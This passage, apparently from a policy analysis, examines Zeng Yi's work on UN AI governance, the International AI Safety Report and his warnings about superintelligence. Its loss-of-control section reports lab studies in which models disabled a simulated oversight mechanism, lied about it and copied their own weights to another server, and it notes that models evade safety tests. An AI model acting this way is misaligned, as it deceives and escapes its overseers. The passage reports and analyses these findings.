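In October 2025 Zeng said on a programme of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that "we cannot expect one platform to solve all problems", according to CGTN's *Expert*. He said the G20, the BRICS countries and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation would deal with their own challenges, and the UN's role was to "inspire different mechanisms" so that each organisation could contribute. In CGTN's summary, only the UN could bring these efforts together.

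The role Zeng described for the UN in 2025 is compatible with the "central role" of 2023, though it sounds more modest. He had asked for the UN to lead in setting up a framework, and others could do most of the work within it. The 2025 role is also close to the Advisory Body's description of the UN as an "enabling connector" between existing initiatives.

Zeng's work for the World Internet Conference goes much further. The conference began as an annual Chinese event and is now an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng leads its AI safety and governance programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The programme's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, cites documents from as late as September 2025. It is also a joint text, and its dozens of contributors include Zhang Linghan and three other former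 members of the Advisory Body. But most of the writing group came from institutions where Zeng works, so the report is probably better evidence of his views than the UN report.

Zeng and colleagues propose a global platform for AI safety and governance with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would coordinate the UN's agencies, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions could gradually place obligations on its member states. An appendix adds further mechanisms:

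- Governments would monitor the most capable models and report misuse risks across borders.
- Regular reviews would compare countries' conduct with their commitments, so that breaking them would cost a country its good name.
- In an emergency, governments could act together to suspend dangerous experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze flows of money.
- The obligations on each country would depend on its wealth and technical ability.

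The Advisory Body had listed several of these powers for a possible future agency. Zeng and colleagues don't use the word "agency", and they would build on the UN's existing Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Still, a platform that oversees states under binding conventions is much closer to an agency than to the small office of 2024. Zeng and colleagues don't address the Advisory Body's main objection, that governments did not want to pay for an agency, or explain why a government would let others halt its own companies' models.

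The platform also complicates what Zeng said on television, because he and his colleagues would not welcome every mechanism outside the UN. They welcome other organisations as long as the UN coordinates them, but they criticise export controls on technology and "small cliques" of countries that write exclusive rules.

Chinese officials have used similar language for years. At the 2023 Security Council debate, Zhang Jun supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles for AI (CGTN, 2023). *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) collects later official statements. MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample. In October 2023 the foreign ministry backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution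 to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered to take part in talks on "robust rules" with the UN at their core.

The Chinese government has also looked beyond the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Three months later Zeng said that no one platform can solve everything, which would have suited both that policy and his own experience of UN committees.

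Zeng's views on institutions are therefore hard to tell apart from Beijing's, but this does not prove that he takes them from the government. He called for a central UN role on the same day as the ambassador, and a scholar who disagreed with the policy might avoid the subject on state television.

Zeng and Chinese officials differ more clearly on the dangers of AI. Zhang Jun compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to keep a stop button, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control. Zeng speaks openly of extinction. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

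### The UN Scientific Panel

The scientific panel was proposed and set up in less than two years. The Compact approved the idea in principle, and the General Assembly then settled the panel's terms in a resolution that also set up the policy dialogue. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members, who included Song Haitao and Wang Jian but not Zeng.

It is unclear why Zeng was left out. He may not have applied, or the Chinese government may have preferred other candidates. The UN may also have wanted new people after the Advisory Body. The appointments don't show that Zeng had lost favour in Beijing, which had nominated him for the Safety Report's panel.

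The UN Scientific Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Zeng and colleagues had wanted the panel not only to advise governments but also to lead a worldwide effort to explain AI to the public, particularly in developing countries. They also wanted it to help sort risks so that the most serious go straight to heads of government.

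## Advising on the International AI Safety Report

Zeng is not a member of the UN Scientific Panel, but since February 2024 he has advised on the International AI Safety Report, which predates the panel and reviews AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to manage them. Advisers comment on the text but do not write it, so he has had less direct control over the report than he had as a drafter at UNESCO.

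### How the Safety Report is made

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, including China, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. The UK government (2025) has promised to provide the secretariat until the countries agree on a long-term home for the project.

Britain announced the panel and published the rules on the same day, 1 February 2024. In a press release, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, ministers named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. The rules themselves, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the last word. Bengio decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the wording. The panel's part has four steps:

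1. The panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding, and comments on drafts.
2. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.
3. Bengio and the secretariat look for consensus. If they don't find it, Bengio decides.
4. Panel members receive a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member probably has the most influence early on. In the foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for helping to shape the report's scope before it commented on the full draft. Members may also gain more influence by threatening to record a dissent than by recording one, since a public objection from a large country would hurt a report meant to show international agreement.

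These rules applied only to the interim and full versions of the first report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process with more reviewers for the second report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

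Chinese views could also reach the text through others besides Zeng. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, was in the writing group for all three editions. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers each time, and the Chinese company Zhipu reviewed the January 2025 edition.

### Zeng's place in each edition

TechRound reported Zeng's nomination when the panel was announced, and he has kept the seat since.

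| Document | China's member | American member | Section for differing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Zeng | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce | Two entries, both from Ireland's member |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Zeng | Saif Khan | None |
| Panel list, July 2025 | Zeng | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce | Does not apply |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Zeng is on the author list; the contributors' page names only countries | United States not listed | None |

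China could have replaced Zeng. The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each AI summit, and Britain, the United States and the United Arab Emirates all changed their nominees between May 2024 and July 2025. Zeng had signed two public warnings about AI in 2023, so the government presumably knew his views when it nominated him. Either it kept him because it had no serious complaint about him, or it didn't care much about the seat.

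The only dissenter on record is Ciarán Seoighe, then of Science Foundation Ireland. He thought the interim report's tone was "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would take less notice of it as a result. He also asked for more on human rights assessments and on AI's effects on education and democracy. Zeng recorded no dissent. The section for dissent covered only disagreements that remained at the end, so he may have been satisfied with the text or won a change earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its reviewers' comments, but the Safety Report's rules don't require this, which makes it very hard to trace any sentence to Zeng.

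*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, all of the original 30 except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why when a journalist asked. The Trump administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects, as it did from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the month before publication. China's decision to stay is little evidence of its view of the findings, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

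Panel members are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Seoighe said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he had acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. If other members did the same, a nominee's comments could include the views of many colleagues and, in Zeng's case, possibly those of officials.

Zeng speaks about AI risk in China. In February 2026, the month the report's second edition came out, he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) mention the UN Scientific Panel but not the Safety Report. China Daily covered the new edition separately and quoted Bengio and Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers. Zeng could have briefed officials or colleagues in private, so the interview is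 weak evidence about how seriously he took this part of the job.

### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, an AI system would need the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to make payments.

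Most of the evidence on ability comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model copied them to a new server. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so a good safety test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

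A harmful tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not cause a loss of control. The agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement may soon be out of date, because the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

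Bengio and colleagues are much less certain about the future. They do not take a side in the disagreement among experts over whether human extinction is plausible. They conclude that there is not enough evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies will grow into a real danger, but they warn that managing the risk could take a lot of preparation.

Zeng understands loss of control differently. In April 2026 he said it depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can tell when to step in. The first condition is close to what Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really govern. Bengio and colleagues leave this out of their main analysis but cover parts of it in a chapter on human autonomy.

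The evidence there is more ordinary but supports some of Zeng's concern. In one study, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both results suggest that human oversight can weaken while people remain formally in charge, but they are far from showing a risk of extinction.

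### What Zeng has signed

According to MIRI, Zeng signed the two best-known warnings of 2023. The first, an open letter in March, called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The second, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in May, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

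He also signed three statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The signatory list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes him for Oxford in 2023 and for Beijing and Venice in 2024, but not for Shanghai in 2025, which he may not have attended. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* names Bengio as one of the four scientists who started the series. The first meeting took place three months before the Safety Report's panel was announced, so Bengio probably knew Zeng's opinions before China nominated him.

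The October 2025 statement on superintelligence went further than the 2023 letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Zeng very probably signed it. In April 2026 he described it as a statement raised by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan "and me", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

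### The Sanders panel and later remarks

Zeng made that remark on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) dates it to the evening of 29 April, which was the morning of 30 April for Zeng and Xue in China. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. He also argued that people could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence, by crediting present AI with an understanding it lacks.

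In support, he cited research by his Beijing institute, which he said had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society. He called AI a "mirror" that learns bad behaviour from human data. This may explain where some harmful behaviour comes from, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

Zeng inferred from two mathematical results that provably safe AI may be impossible, and that scientists should try to make AI as safe as they can. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing then proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

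The theorems support Zeng's conclusion less than he suggested. They rule out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about a single program, and engineers have proved important properties of some compilers and operating systems. A bigger obstacle is probably that nobody can state mathematically what "safe" means in the outside world. His conclusion may still be right. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio and the other contributors had made the more modest claim that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees of safety.

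By July 2026 Zeng had dropped the "maybe". At the World Peace Forum in Beijing, he said people can never build a provably safe AI and should therefore never use AI to make decisions for them, according to *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report from the news site Guancha (观察者网). (The Chinese text has "possibly safe", most likely a mishearing of "provably".) The second claim does not follow from the first. Nobody can prove that a doctor or an aircraft is completely safe either, and people reasonably rely on both. Whether to rely on AI should depend on how large the remaining risk is and whether someone can correct a mistake in time.

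He also repeated, almost word for word, the extinction warning he had given the Security Council, and Guancha's report adds no detail to it. Guancha calls Zeng a chair professor at Renmin University and does not mention the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though China Daily had still listed him at the Academy's Institute of Automation in February.

Zeng does not oppose powerful AI, but in the China Daily interview he said it is better "to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. He expected the usual method of training AI on human feedback to fail with superintelligence, and hoped that AI would instead develop its own empathy and altruism. This hope is hard to reconcile with his demand for human control, because an AI that acted on its own moral judgement might refuse an instruction it thought wrong, and people would have to trust that it was right.

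### Why Zeng can go further than the report

The Safety Report's rules forbid policy recommendations, such as a call to pause AI or ban superintelligence. Bengio could not have included Zeng's proposal even if Zeng had persuaded every other member of the panel.

The two kinds of text also have different standards of evidence. The report's writers have to describe where experts disagree, whereas someone who signs a statement only has to say what they believe. Bengio, who chairs the report, is in much the same position as Zeng. He has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but the report presents this as a disputed possibility. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual.

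None of this shows that Zeng argued for his personal views on the panel. As a government nominee, he may have been more cautious there than on stage with Sanders.

### The case that the warnings are overstated

According to Bengio and colleagues, sceptics mainly argue that AI will never develop the abilities that a loss of control requires, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some sceptics helped produce the report. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued elsewhere that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, which would leave time to notice and fix problems.

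There is also a practical argument against acting on a risk so poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues accept that governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work. If the sceptics are right, a ban on superintelligence would also delay the benefits of AI to prevent something that was never going to happen.

The sceptics' first argument looks weaker than their second, given how fast the relevant abilities have grown. But the second depends on tests and monitoring that models are learning to recognise and sometimes evade. This is a good reason to prepare and perhaps to slow down, though it does not establish Zeng's stronger claim that today's AI could already cause extinction.

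Much of the American criticism of the Sanders panel was about working with Beijing, and it would apply even if Zeng were right about superintelligence. The Washington Post's editorial board called the senator's hopes of cooperation with China dangerous, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard.

In China, too, Zeng is more alarmed than most policymakers, who largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The gap may be narrowing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for slowing down, as *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out. Zeng had done so nine months earlier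 in an interview with the Party's newspaper.
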